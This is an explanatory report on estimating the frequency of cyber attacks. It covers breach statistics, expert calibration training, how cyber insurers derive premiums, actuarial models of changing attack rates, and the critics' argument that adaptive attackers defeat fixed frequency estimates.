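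Verizon's report has no denominator of this kind. In an appendix, the cyber risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns that "ransomware was present in 48% of breaches" does not mean that a company has a 48% chance of ransomware. The figure applies only to organizations that suffered a breach that somebody detected and reported. A company would need another source for its yearly chance of such a breach. If that chance were 5%, and the company resembled those in the data, its yearly chance of a breach involving ransomware would be about 2.4%.

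### Claims and a company's own history

Insurers have a better denominator because they know exactly how many policies they have sold, and they use claims per policy to help set premiums. But their customers may not resemble other firms. In the UK survey, 47% of businesses had some form of cyber insurance, and the share was higher among small and medium-sized businesses than among the very smallest.

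Claims records also depend on what the policies cover, so they omit uninsured losses, however serious. The data in Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) consist of insurable losses that insurers have paid or set money aside for. Many recent claims are still open, so their final cost is uncertain.

Martin-Vegue considers a company's own history the strongest evidence it has. This is surely right for fraudulent emails, of which a company may log thousands. That history is much less helpful for estimating how often a customer database will be stolen, because a record with no thefts is weak evidence about a rare event. Even at an average of 0.3 thefts a year, a company would have a 5% chance of going ten years without one.

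An analyst can combine such a record with outside data using Bayes' theorem. Suppose the experience of similar firms counts as much as watching this company for 20 years and seeing one theft. Adding the company's own ten years without a theft makes the combined record one theft in 30 years, so the estimated annual rate falls from 5% to 3.3%. This assumes that attackers were equally interested in the company throughout the ten years.

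Other internal evidence is harder to convert into a number. Martin-Vegue imagines a hospital that criminals have successfully phished twice in 18 months and where 28% of staff click on simulated phishing emails. The hospital concludes that it is more vulnerable than its sector's baseline, and training then cuts the click rate to 8%. The hospital should clearly raise its estimate at first and lower it after the training, but the example doesn't show by how much. An expert would have to decide, for instance, whether to raise the estimate by a fifth or triple it.

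### Training experts to know what they don't know

Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen make the best-known case for relying on such experts in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016). They argue that estimating probabilities is a skill people can learn. Their training starts with general-knowledge questions, such as when a historical event happened. For each question, participants give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. A well-calibrated person would be right about nine times in ten, but most beginners, like the people Coleman describes, give ranges that are too narrow.

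The trainer then teaches ways to correct this, such as an imaginary bet. You choose between two bets that each pay $1,000. You win the first if the answer lies in your range, and the second if you draw a marked ticket from a bag in which 90% of the tickets are marked. If you prefer the ticket, you are less than 90% sure of your range and should widen it. If you prefer to bet on your range, it is too wide. Participants also look for reasons why they might be wrong, and repeat the exercise with new questions until their hit rate matches their stated confidence.

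Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over to real forecasts. In an earlier book, *How to Measure Anything*, Hubbard reports that he trained 16 analysts at an IT research firm, then asked them to judge 20 predictions about their industry. Their confidence matched the outcomes much better than the confidence of 16 untrained clients did. But the groups were small, and the analysts may have been better forecasters to begin with. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of forecasts by thousands of people. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, and training reduced overconfidence.

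Other results are less favorable. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback using a "practical scoring rule", a way of awarding points for answers, did not improve people's calibration. Designers of calibration training programs have to choose how to award points. The app described in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), for example, gives users thousands of questions on trivia, simple mathematics, politics and other subjects, and scores each answer immediately. Any benefit from training may also wear off, and according to *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021), it is unclear how long an expert can go before needing to recalibrate.

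The larger difficulty is that a trainee learns the answer to a trivia question within seconds, whereas a security analyst who puts the chance of a theft at 5% may wait years and learn almost nothing about whether that figure was right. If the true chance were 10%, we would expect about 20 thefts in 200 such forecasts instead of 10, which is enough to expose the error fairly reliably. At ten forecasts a year, this would take two decades. Practice with 90% ranges also does little to teach the difference between a 1% and a 5% chance.

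A person can be well calibrated and still know nothing useful about a particular company. If 5% of firms suffer a theft each year, a forecaster who says "5%" for every firm will be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell a careless bank from a careful one. Calibration training helps experts state their uncertainty more accurately, but it does not teach them who is planning an attack.

Testing experts with questions from their own field is a partial remedy. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) uses a method Roger Cooke published in 1991, in which experts first answer questions with checkable answers. One question is how many new types of ransomware appeared over the last year. When the analysts combine the experts' estimates of attacks, they give more weight to those who did better. These questions test knowledge of security, but recalling last year's total is a different task from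 predicting whether one firm will be attacked next year.

The same gap affects AI panels. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models used in place of experts had average calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, but the models were predicting AI agents' scores on security benchmarks, not how often attacks occur.

Forecasters can test their calibration on real attacks when attacks are frequent and the outcomes are known soon. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) presents a statistical model that estimates, for each known software flaw, the probability that somebody will observe an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, was 0.0162, where 0 is perfect.

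This score is less impressive than it sounds, because low scores are easy to get when events are rare. If attackers exploited 2% of flaws in a month, a forecaster who said 2% every time would score 0.0196. Comparing predicted with observed rates, as the paper also does, is a better check. The model is still useful evidence that calibrated forecasts are possible for some deliberate acts, at least across many flaws and over a month. It does not estimate the chance that a given company will be the victim.

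### Is a wide range better than "medium"?

Hubbard and Seiersen respond to complaints about poor data by arguing that the alternative, the risk matrix, is worse. Many organizations use this kind of grid, on which experts place each risk by its likelihood and impact, often with labels such as "low", "medium" and "high". Hubbard and Seiersen would replace each label with a yearly probability and a 90% range for the loss. An expert who knows little should give a wide range. Managers can then add risks together, compare them with the cost of a defense, and later check how accurate the estimates were.

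They are right about the labels, because two experts might both write "medium" when their numerical ranges would lead to different decisions. Suppose a defense costs $50,000 a year and would prevent thefts that cost $1 million each. On average, it pays for itself if thefts would otherwise occur more than 0.05 times a year. If one expert's range is 0.001 to 0.02, the manager has a clear reason not to buy the defense, even though the top of the range is 20 times the bottom. If the other expert's range is 0.01 to 0.3, better evidence could change the decision and may be worth paying for.

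This advantage comes more from defining the terms than from the mathematics. A company that defines "medium" as a 1% to 10% chance per year has already given a range, though a crude one. Labels may be enough for a company that only needs to decide which of two risks to look at first.

A range also helps only if it reflects the real uncertainty, which is hard to check for rare attacks. An expert may give a narrow range because a wide one looks incompetent, or start from a published figure without noticing that it counts fraudulent emails. A manager is unlikely to spot either problem once a simulation has turned the range into a smooth curve of losses. Using the full spread of published estimates, from 0.21% to 66%, would be honest but would settle very few decisions.

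The reply is a good argument against vague labels, but it doesn't show that the resulting numbers are accurate enough to set a budget or a premium. The most practical improvement is probably to state the event and the comparison group along with the range. "Between 1% and 10% a year" means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to ransomware that stops the business or to any attack that staff noticed, and whether the comparison group is all firms of that size or only those that have already had an incident.

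## How do cyber insurers set the frequency inside a premium?

An insurer sets the price of a policy based on how many claims it expects. Some of this reasoning is public in the United States, because insurers who sell under a state license must send the state regulator the wording of each policy, the questionnaire for applicants and the formula for the premium. State laws forbid premiums that are excessive, too low to support the business, or unfairly different between customers.

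In *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019), Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues collected 235 of these filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, covering 2007 to 2017. They found 69 distinct premium formulas, of which 19 used a flat rate and 50 adjusted a base premium for each customer.

### From a frequency to a price

The flat-rate formulas are the easiest place to see a frequency. The slides for a talk on the study, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues' *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, include an insurer's calculation for "computer attack" cover. The insurer assumed a frequency of 0.20% a year and an average claim of $49,800:

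0.002 × $49,800 = $99.60

This is the expected loss per customer. The insurer wanted to keep 35% of the premium as a "profit load", so the expected loss had to make up the other 65%:

$99.60 / (1 − 0.35) = $153

Simply adding 35% to $99.60 would have given a premium of $134, of which the insurer would have kept only 26%.

The load also leaves some room for error. If the true frequency were 0.31%, claims would use up the whole $153. The insurer would start losing money at a lower frequency than that, because it also has to pay staff and brokers. The assumed 0.20% is slightly below the lowest estimate in Woods and Walter's review. It could still be right, because insurers aim these policies at small businesses and only have to count losses that lead to a claim.

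An insurer will eventually learn from its claims that an estimate is wrong, but a small insurer may wait a long time. With 1,000 customers, it would expect two claims a year at a frequency of 0.20% and about three at 0.31%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To tell the two frequencies apart with any confidence, it would need about 10,000 customers for one year or 1,000 customers for about ten years, by which time the frequency may have changed.

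### Base premiums and multipliers

For larger customers, insurers usually look up a base premium by revenue or assets. At a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) conference, Romanosky gave the example of a company with assets of $2.5 billion to $5 billion, whose base premium was $16,500 (*PrivacyCon 2018 Segment 3 Transcript*, 2018). The insurer then multiplies the base premium by a series of factors.

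One factor depends on the limit, the most the insurer will pay. In a table that Romanosky and colleagues reproduce, this factor is 1 for a limit of $1 million and 2.987 for $5 million. Another factor depends on the industry, and is 0.85 for accounting firms and farms and 1.20 for medical services and government agencies. Insurers may also adjust for security. One Californian insurer asked whether the applicant had an information security policy and whether it reviewed the policy at least once a year. The factor was 0.80 to 0.90 if both answers were yes, and 1.10 to 1.20 if both were no.

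For example, a hospital group with $3 billion in assets that wants a $5 million limit has a premium of $16,500 × 2.987 × 1.20, or about $59,100, before the security questions. Two yes answers lower the premium to between $47,300 and $53,200, and two no answers raise it to between $65,100 and $71,000. The underwriter, who decides whether and on what terms to offer cover, chooses the exact figure within each range.

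No frequency appears in this calculation. The factor of 1.20 might mean that hospitals suffer 20% more attacks than average, or that each attack costs 20% more. Whoever set the $16,500 presumably had some idea of how often large companies are attacked, but readers can't work it out from the table.

The security questions are also a rough guide to the chance of an attack. Romanosky and colleagues found 118 topics in 34 questionnaires, which covered the kind and amount of data a company held much more thoroughly than its technology. Only one questionnaire included a question about the security budget.

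### Where the insurers got their numbers

In 56 of the filings, the insurer explained its prices to the regulator. Many admitted that cyber insurance was new and that they had no reliable loss data. One took its frequency partly from a 2011 survey of computer crime, so its figure depended partly on what that survey counted as an attack. Others relied on their underwriters' judgment, or set figures at what they "believe to be an appropriate level".

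One insurer told the regulator that it could not use its own claims because it had had none in three years. A short record without claims is weak evidence of low risk, as it is for a single company.

Several insurers based their estimates on other kinds of insurance. One estimated the trend in cyber losses from ten years of fiduciary liability claims, which typically concern the mismanagement of pension and benefit plans. It argued that the two products had similar limits and that claims would probably develop in a similar way. That may be reasonable for the cost of a claim, since both involve lawyers and courts. It is a poor guide to frequency, because fiduciary claims don't depend on criminals searching for vulnerable targets, as many cyber claims do.

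Other insurers copied their competitors' prices. Romanosky told the FTC conference that this is common in insurance and "probably fine". A new insurer can reasonably start from the price of a rival with better data. But if most insurers copy each other, similar prices are not evidence that they independently reached the same estimate.

Regulators treated these prices as provisional. One regulator told an insurer to keep separate statistics for its cyber policies, review them annually and file new rates where needed. The filings end in 2017, and insurers have since paid many more claims, so these admissions apply to the early market and not necessarily to insurers' understanding of the risk today.

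### Working backward from prices to losses

If insurers know something about the risk, it should be possible to infer it from what they charge. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, tried this with 26 Californian filings. They calculated 6,828 prices for an imaginary retailer with $50 million in revenue, covering every combination of limit and deductible that the insurers offered (the deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays).

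One insurer would charge this retailer a base premium of $5,225. A $25,000 deductible reduces it by 5%, so cover with a $1 million limit costs $4,964. Doubling the limit raises the price by 13.2%, so the second million of cover costs $655 a year. The insurer would pay out on the second million only after a loss of more than $1 million plus the deductible, and would pay at most $1 million on it. If the price equals the expected payout, the chance of a loss large enough to reach the second million must be at least 0.066% a year, or about once in 1,500 years, and the chance of a loss large enough to use it up must be at most 0.066%.

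Woods and colleagues extended this reasoning to whole loss distributions. For each insurer's filing, they used a computer to fit six standard families of distribution, matching expected payouts to the insurer's prices as closely as possible, and kept the best fit. They then averaged the 26 results, much as Francis Galton averaged fairgoers' guesses of an ox's weight.

On the average curve, the retailer has a 2.3% chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. This is probably too high, because Woods and colleagues treated the whole premium as expected claims. With a 35% load, as in the $153 example, the chance falls to about 1.5%. The insurers also disagree considerably. On the average curve, the chance of a loss above $2.5 million is about 0.34%, at least five times what the insurer that charges $655 for the second million of cover appears to assume.

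The study's best-known figure, an expected loss of $428,000 a year, is much less reliable. The average base premium for this kind of cover was only $7,211. Most of the gap comes from losses above the policy limits. Prices contain almost no information about these losses, because an insurer with a $1 million limit pays the same for a $2 million loss as for a $2 billion one. A single filing, whose best-fitting curve allowed for enormous losses, raised the average expected loss from about $193,000 to $428,000.

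The method also cannot correct the insurers' mistakes. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that insurers may deliberately underprice to gather claims data or to balance their exposure to natural disasters.

### Models in which the rate changes

The flat-rate insurer used one frequency for every customer and every month. Actuaries have models that drop this assumption. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, sort cyber risks into three classes according to how one customer's losses relate to another's:

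- *Idiosyncratic* risks affect one customer independently of the rest, as when an employee makes a mistake.
- *Systematic* risks come from a weakness that many customers share, such as a flaw in software they all use.
- *Systemic* risks spread from one organization to another, as a computer worm does, or arise from strategic interaction.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers and expects an average of 50 claims a year, or 0.05 per customer. The table shows four ways of arriving at that average. The standard deviation measures how much the yearly total typically differs from the average.

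| Model | Assumption | Average claims | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.05 per customer all year | 50 | 7 |
| Rate that varies with time | Rises steadily from 0.04 to 0.06 during the year | 50 | 7 |
| Random rate shared by all customers | 0.03 in nine years out of ten, 0.23 in the other | 50 | 60 |
| Self-exciting | 25 initial attacks, each causing 0.5 more on average | 50 | 14 |

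For idiosyncratic risks, actuaries can use a Poisson process whose rate λ(t) changes over time. The expected number of claims is then the area under the rate curve, ∫λ(t)dt. In the second row the rate averages 0.05, so the year's results look exactly like those of a constant rate. A changing rate is therefore not a problem in itself if the insurer knows how it will change. One version that Awiszus and colleagues describe is

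λ(t) = exp(f(x) + g(t))

where f depends on the customer's characteristics, such as size and industry, and g depends on the date. An insurer can estimate both from past claims, but to price next year's policies it has to guess how g will continue.

Systematic risks call for a *Cox process*, in which the rate itself is random. In the third row, all customers have a low rate in most years, but in about one year in ten, criminals find a flaw in software that everyone uses, and the insurer receives about 230 claims instead of 30. The claims are independent given the rate, but nobody knows the rate in advance. The expected loss is the same as in the first row, yet an insurer that has set aside money for only 100 claims will run out about once a decade.

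Experience can also mislead this insurer. It has a 35% chance of going ten years without a bad year. Its records would then show a rate of 0.03, and it might cut its prices by 40% just as a competitor did the same.

Systemic risks need a model in which one attack makes others more likely. A standard choice is the *Hawkes process*, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes:

λ(t) = μ + Σ α exp(−β(t − tᵢ))

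Here μ is the background rate and the tᵢ are the times of earlier attacks. Each attack raises the rate by α, and the increase fades at a speed set by β. On average, each attack directly causes α/β more. If that ratio is 0.5, 25 background attacks cause 12.5 more, which cause 6.25 more, and so on, for a total of 25 / (1 − 0.5) = 50. If the ratio were 0.8, the total would be 125. At a ratio of 1 or above, there is no stable average, and the outbreak grows until no victims are left or somebody stops it.

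This reasonably describes a burglar who returns to an easy house or tells others about it. Awiszus and colleagues also cite a 2021 statistical analysis that found autocorrelation in the number of attacks, meaning that the count in one period helps predict the count in another. That is evidence against independence, but it doesn't identify the cause, because a random shared rate can produce the same pattern.

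Awiszus and colleagues consider classical actuarial methods suitable for the first two classes of risk but not for systemic risk. They count strategic interaction as systemic risk and use game theory to model it. None of the formulas above has a term for an attacker who examines the defenses before choosing whom to attack.

### Contracts that make a wrong rate less costly

Insurers don't rely on the frequency alone, because the usual policy lasts one year and an insurer that has underestimated the rate can charge more at renewal or decline to renew. A company that builds a sea wall, by contrast, depends on its estimate of flooding for decades.

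A policy's limit caps what the insurer can lose by misjudging the probability of an attack. Romanosky and colleagues reported typical limits of $10 million to $25 million for policies costing $10,000 to $25,000 a year. Large companies stack policies from several insurers into a "tower". Romanosky told the FTC conference that the credit bureau Equifax had a tower of about $125 million when criminals stole its data, and that everyone expected the company's losses to exceed that amount. Equifax itself had to bear any losses above the tower.

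A retention, or deductible, leaves the first part of each loss to the customer, so the insurer doesn't pay for many of the small, common incidents that surveys count inconsistently. In the filing with the $5,225 base premium, raising the deductible from $10,000 to $100,000 cuts the price by 18%.

Insurers can also exclude an event, so that they don't need to know its frequency. Romanosky and colleagues examined 67 policies and found that more than half excluded war, military action or terrorism. Almost half excluded extortion or ransom, while about a third covered it. But an exclusion only helps if it's clear what it excludes, and lawyers still dispute when an attack by a foreign government counts as an act of war.

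The insurer can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to cover the bad year in the table. Suppose each claim costs $50,000 and a reinsurer agrees to pay every claim beyond the first 100 in a year. The reinsurer expects to pay about 130 claims once every ten years, or an average of $650,000 a year. The insurer can pass this on by adding $650 to each of its 1,000 premiums. Gallagher's *Do Actuaries Dream of Cyber Cats* describes actuaries following the same procedure on a larger scale. They average catastrophe losses over 10,000 or 50,000 simulated years, then divide the result among policies, either equally or in proportion to exposure.

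Reinsurance protects the insurer from ruin, but the reinsurer must still estimate how often bad years occur. If they come once in five years, the charge should be $1,300 instead of $650, and running more simulations will not show which is right. *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot*, from the reinsurer Gen Re, compares much of the extreme end of cyber risk to a bet on drawing an amber marble from an urn when nobody knows how many of the marbles are amber. It argues that such a bet has no calculable fair price.

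Insurers can also try to reduce the rate after they have sold the policy. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) describes how insurers scan customers' internet-facing systems for weaknesses and warn those at risk. The report, published by the Geneva Association, a body of insurance chief executives, includes an account by staff of the insurer Coalition. They explain that cyber insurers cannot wait years for claims data because attackers may have changed tactics by then. Fire insurers in the late 1800s could take years to find out that sprinklers reduced claims, because fires did not adapt to the sprinklers.

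In 2024, 45% of ransomware claims in Coalition's data began with access through a virtual private network, which staff use to connect from outside the office. An insurer that learns of a new flaw in such a product can, within days, warn customers who use the product, without first estimating how many criminals will exploit the flaw. But the warnings only work if customers act on them. In one survey that Pain and Romanosky cite, nearly a third of respondents did not know their policy included any free risk management services.

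### How insurers price the risk in 2026

Pain and Romanosky conclude that most insurers still struggle to assess cyber risk accurately. Underwriting has improved since the early filings, and insurers now turn away some applicants with weak security. Allianz, for example, refused to cover an airport that did not require a second proof of identity for remote access and managed its backups poorly. But insurers seldom see much of a customer's internal systems, and external scans reveal only some of its weaknesses.

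Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen studied policies sold through a large US broker between 2019 and 2022. Companies with recent incidents or poor security scores from outside vendors were more likely to buy insurance, but the scores had no meaningful effect on premiums. Insurers instead limited their exposure mainly by capping the amount of cover, particularly for large firms.

Insurers also seemed to rely more on applicants' own descriptions of their security than on the vendors' scores when deciding whom to cover, although earlier research had found the scores useful for predicting incidents. This may be reasonable, since Ning notes that often only large insurers have access to the scores, and that vendors sometimes revise them after an incident, which makes them look better at prediction than they were. The data are also several years old, and some of the analysis covers only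 2021 and 2022, when premiums were rising sharply, though they have since fallen. Still, insurers' preference for capping cover is what one would expect if they doubted they could price each customer correctly.

### What a price proves

If an insurer collects $153 a year from each of 10,000 customers and stays profitable for several years, its estimate of expected loss was about right, or at least not far too low, for those customers in those years. But the price alone does not determine the frequency, because an expected loss of $99.60 could come from a 0.20% chance of a $49,800 claim or a 0.10% chance of a $99,600 claim. A profit on the whole group also does not show that the rate was right for any one company, or that the insurer has correctly judged the chance of a year like the one with 230 claims.

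Woods and colleagues suggest that competition should improve prices, because an insurer that notices its rivals are charging too much can undercut them and win their customers. This is a sensible reason to think that prices contain some information, but it is weaker when insurers copy each other. Competition can also push prices below expected losses until claims force insurers to raise them.

A market price shows that somebody is willing to carry a limited part of the risk for a year. This helps a company decide whether to buy cover, but it doesn't show how often attacks will happen. Merchants in 14th-century Italy could insure voyages into uncharted waters even though nobody had records of how many ships sank there. Likewise, an insurer could sell a capped one-year policy against harm by AI agents before anyone knows how often such harm occurs.

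## Why do critics say that an adaptive attacker has no fixed frequency?

Critics argue that an attacker who responds to defenses has no fixed frequency to estimate. An insurer that underestimates the rate of attacks can charge more at the next renewal, but a company that uses a rate to choose its defenses has a harder problem, because attackers may respond to whatever it chooses.

The argument usually combines four claims:

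- If a company hardens one target, attackers move to another.
- Attackers prefer weak and valuable targets, so frequency, susceptibility and loss tend to be high together.
- The rate of attacks depends on the defenses that the company is using the rate to choose.
- Attackers know things that the analyst doesn't.

In *Risks of Risk-Based Security* (2007), a column for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, the longtime computer-security researcher Donn Parker combined several of these reasons. He wrote that the frequency and impact of future incidents depend on each other in ways nobody knows, and that unknown enemies control both. Enemies who cannot exploit one vulnerability often try another, and they may know of vulnerabilities that the defenders have missed. Parker concluded that security risk is "not measurable", by which he meant the risk of rare acts such as fraud, espionage and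 sabotage. For routine losses such as virus attacks, he thought companies could calculate the return on security spending from experience.

The claims need separate answers. Better arithmetic can deal with some of them, but one can make every possible estimate wrong.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Much of the theory comes from an argument about terrorism. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticized a formula that US agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. FAIR analysts multiply similar quantities but start with a frequency instead of a probability of attack. Cox objected that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its three terms and cannot be used to work out how best to divide a budget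 among defenses. He also argued that directly assessing the probability of an intelligent opponent's actions, without modeling how the opponent pursues its goals, can give ambiguous or mistaken results.

In the same year, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. The report reviewed a 2006 assessment in which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents by risk. DHS had used an event tree, a branching diagram of possible events that engineers developed for problems such as reactor accidents. It had asked experts for the probability of each branch, including the terrorists' own decisions. The Council's committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It advised DHS to delete the stage of the tree that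 estimated how often terrorist groups start attacks, and not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

The committee also complained of mathematical mistakes and needless complexity, so its verdict did not rest only on the argument about adversaries. DHS (2008) replied that only one of the alleged mistakes was real and that it had not affected the results. The department said its experts had already considered the terrorists' goals and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. It also said that one committee member had agreed at a 2007 meeting that experts could do this. DHS called the use of such probabilities as inputs "scientifically debatable" at worst.

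Five members of the committee restated the criticism for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined applying the method before September 11, 2001. They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and airplanes as the weapon, and that multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This is one of their weaker arguments, because any attack described in that much detail is unlikely, and an analyst has to add up the risks of all possible attacks. For example, a thousand possible attacks with a 0.1% chance each add up to one expected attack.

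Barry Ezell and colleagues defended DHS's approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that every probability is conditional on what we currently know, and that terrorism is no different from natural hazards in this. Brown and Cox identified this claim as the central mistake in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since one of Ezell's co-authors had managed the DHS assessment and Gerald Brown had served on the committee that rejected it.

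### Attackers who move to another target

Suppose a company has two sites and faces one attack a year on average. Attackers choose site A 90% of the time and site B 10% of the time, and half of all attacks succeed, so the company expects 0.5 losses a year. It then hardens site A, where only 10% of attacks will now succeed. An analyst who leaves the frequencies alone gets

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14

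This looks like a fall of 72%. But suppose that a share d of the attackers who would have chosen A now choose B. The expected number of losses is then

0.9(1 − d) × 0.1 + (0.1 + 0.9d) × 0.5 = 0.14 + 0.36d

If half of them move, the company expects 0.32 losses a year. If all of them move, it expects 0.5, the same as before it spent the money. If 70% of attacks on B succeed, full displacement raises the company's expected losses from 0.52 to 0.7 a year.

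The company doesn't need to know d exactly. If each loss costs $1 million and the hardening costs $200,000 a year, the hardening pays for itself as long as d is below about 44%.

If site B belongs to another firm, the company's own expected losses fall from 0.45 to 0.09(1 − d), so it benefits when more attackers move to B, while the other firm bears the added losses. Displacement is therefore a more serious objection for a government, or an insurer that covers both firms, than for a single company using FAIR.

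Criminologists have spent decades looking for displacement in ordinary crime. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made crimes harder or riskier to commit in particular settings, and concluded that displacement was the exception. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, the evaluators had checked for displacement 572 times and found it 26% of the time. In 27% of the checks they found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also fell at places or times that the project did not cover.

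The 26% measures how often researchers found any displacement, not how many crimes moved, so it is not an estimate of d. A smaller analysis of 13 studies is more relevant. It found that where crime moved to other places, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction the project achieved, so the projects still reduced crime overall. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, reached a similar conclusion about police operations concentrated on small areas, calling displacement "far from inevitable".

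CREST's *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures*, a later review from a British center for research on security threats, found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that had tried to measure it. This higher share doesn't necessarily mean that displacement is more common than Guerette and Bowers found, because it counts studies, and one study may check for several kinds of displacement. The evaluations in their review averaged between five and six checks each, so more than half of the evaluations could have found some displacement even though only 26% of the checks did.

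There are good reasons to expect more displacement online. Nearly half of the checks were for movement to another place, and burglars and street dealers tend to stay near places they know. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) says that moving is effectively "free" for a cybercriminal, who can get around a blacklist by changing a server's address or domain name. The policing center adds that offenders who want money are more likely than others to look for a new target, and that researchers may miss offenders who switch to crimes such as internet fraud.

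Still, displacement is not inevitable, even when the motive is money. Tighter security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s reduced crime there, and there was no evidence that the offenders turned to other kinds of robbery. New identity checks in Sweden greatly reduced check fraud, also without visible displacement. An analyst could reasonably assume a higher d for ransomware than for burglary, but these studies do not justify assuming a d of 1.

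Displacement limits how a rate can be used, but it does not show that no rate exists. In the example, the total stays at one attack a year for any value of d. The analyst is wrong to assume that site A will face the same attacks after the company hardens it.

### Attackers who choose weak and valuable targets

Now suppose that half of a company's databases each face two attacks a year, 40% of which succeed. Nobody attacks the other half, and no attack on them would succeed. The average database faces one attack a year, and the average susceptibility is 20%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.2 losses per database per year. The true average is twice that:

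½ × (2 × 0.4) + ½ × (0 × 0) = 0.4

The average of the product of two quantities equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 0.2. The error grows if the loss is correlated too. Suppose a successful attack costs $2 million at the databases that attackers choose and would cost nothing at the others. Multiplying the three averages gives $200,000 per database per year, but the true figure is $800,000.

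Multiplying averages can also put risks in the wrong order. At a second company, every database faces one attack a year with a 30% chance of success, so the average is 0.3 losses. Multiplying averages gives only 0.2 for the first company, so an analyst who does this will rank the second company as riskier, although the first actually averages 0.4 losses.

The same problem arises when one target's weakness varies over time. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success reaches some threshold. Suppose a company's defenses vary from day to day, so that this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An attacker who waits for at least a 50% chance attacks on half of all days and succeeds in 75% of those attacks. One who waits for at least 90% attacks on a tenth of days and succeeds in 95% of those attacks. If the company tests its defenses on randomly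 chosen days, it will find an average chance of 50%, which is lower than either attacker's success rate.

In *Know your cyber blind spots*, published by the actuarial firm Milliman, Harner, Beck and Fleisher (2020) criticize models that assume the number of attacks is unrelated to the damage each one does. They think this assumption may be acceptable for car accidents but not for an opponent with a strategy. A state-backed group might carry out many minor attacks to gather information and make the victim complacent before a single serious one. If the minor attacks cost $5,000 each, a company that fits its model before the serious attack will have a long and consistent record of $5,000 losses.

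Multiplying before averaging fixes most of these errors. An analyst who calculates the losses for each group of databases separately gets 0.4, and so does one who counts past losses. The Open Group already recommends separate analyses for groups of attackers that differ significantly. Harner and colleagues prefer a Bayesian network. An analyst could also treat the minor and serious attacks as two FAIR scenarios, but the serious one would then need its own frequency, and the company's records would contain little evidence for it.

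Correlation therefore makes one particular calculation unreliable, but the loss rate of 0.4 is still well defined. A count of past losses already reflects the attackers' preferences, as long as those preferences and the defenses stay the same.

### Estimates that change the thing they estimate

The purpose of the analysis is usually to change the defenses. If λ(x) is the rate of attacks when a company has defenses x, its records show λ(x₀), the rate under the old defenses. To decide whether to buy a new product, the company needs λ(x₁), the rate under the new defenses, which it has never observed. For a flood wall, the two rates are the same because the wall doesn't affect the rainfall.

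The company can still estimate the rate of attack, but it needs a separate estimate for each defense it might choose. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, proposed a method in which the likelihood of each threat changes as defenders invest in security. FAIR analysts can make a similar adjustment by revising the probability of action, although most skip that factor.

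The problem is worse if attackers respond to the estimate itself. In an example from Brown and Cox, a defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns the ranking and chooses the third, avoiding the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they may be too hard. The attack the experts rank as most likely will therefore never happen, even if they reorder the list.

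The reverse can happen too. If the attacker is unsure what will work and copies whichever attack the defender's analysis ranked most likely to succeed, the top-ranked attack is the one that happens. The experts' predictions would then be right every time, even if they had chosen them at random.

However, a forecast can sometimes be right even after people react to it. Suppose companies spend more on security when a published forecast is high, and this spending discourages attackers, so that a forecast of e attacks a year leads to 1 − 0.5e attacks. A forecast of one attack would lead to only half an attack and be wrong, but a forecast of two-thirds would lead to two-thirds and be right. In this case, an analyst who understands the reaction can allow for it. In the example of the five attacks, no ranking would still be right after people reacted to it.

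That example applies only if the attacker sees the defender's analysis and uses it in one particular way. Criminals seldom see a company's internal risk estimates, though they can often see some of the resulting defenses. Self-defeating estimates are therefore a greater concern when a government publishes its priorities than when a retailer keeps its estimates confidential.

The National Research Council went further. It believed that after a first bioterrorist attack, all the assumptions and values in the DHS model would change, so the earlier analysis would no longer apply. That is plausible for an event that would transform national policy, but much less so for frequent attacks, such as the fraudulent emails a bank receives many times a day.

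Of the four claims, this one most undermines the idea of a rate. If the attacker reacts to the defenses, no single frequency is correct for every choice the company might make. There may be no correct estimate at all, however good the data, if the attacker reacts against the estimate itself.

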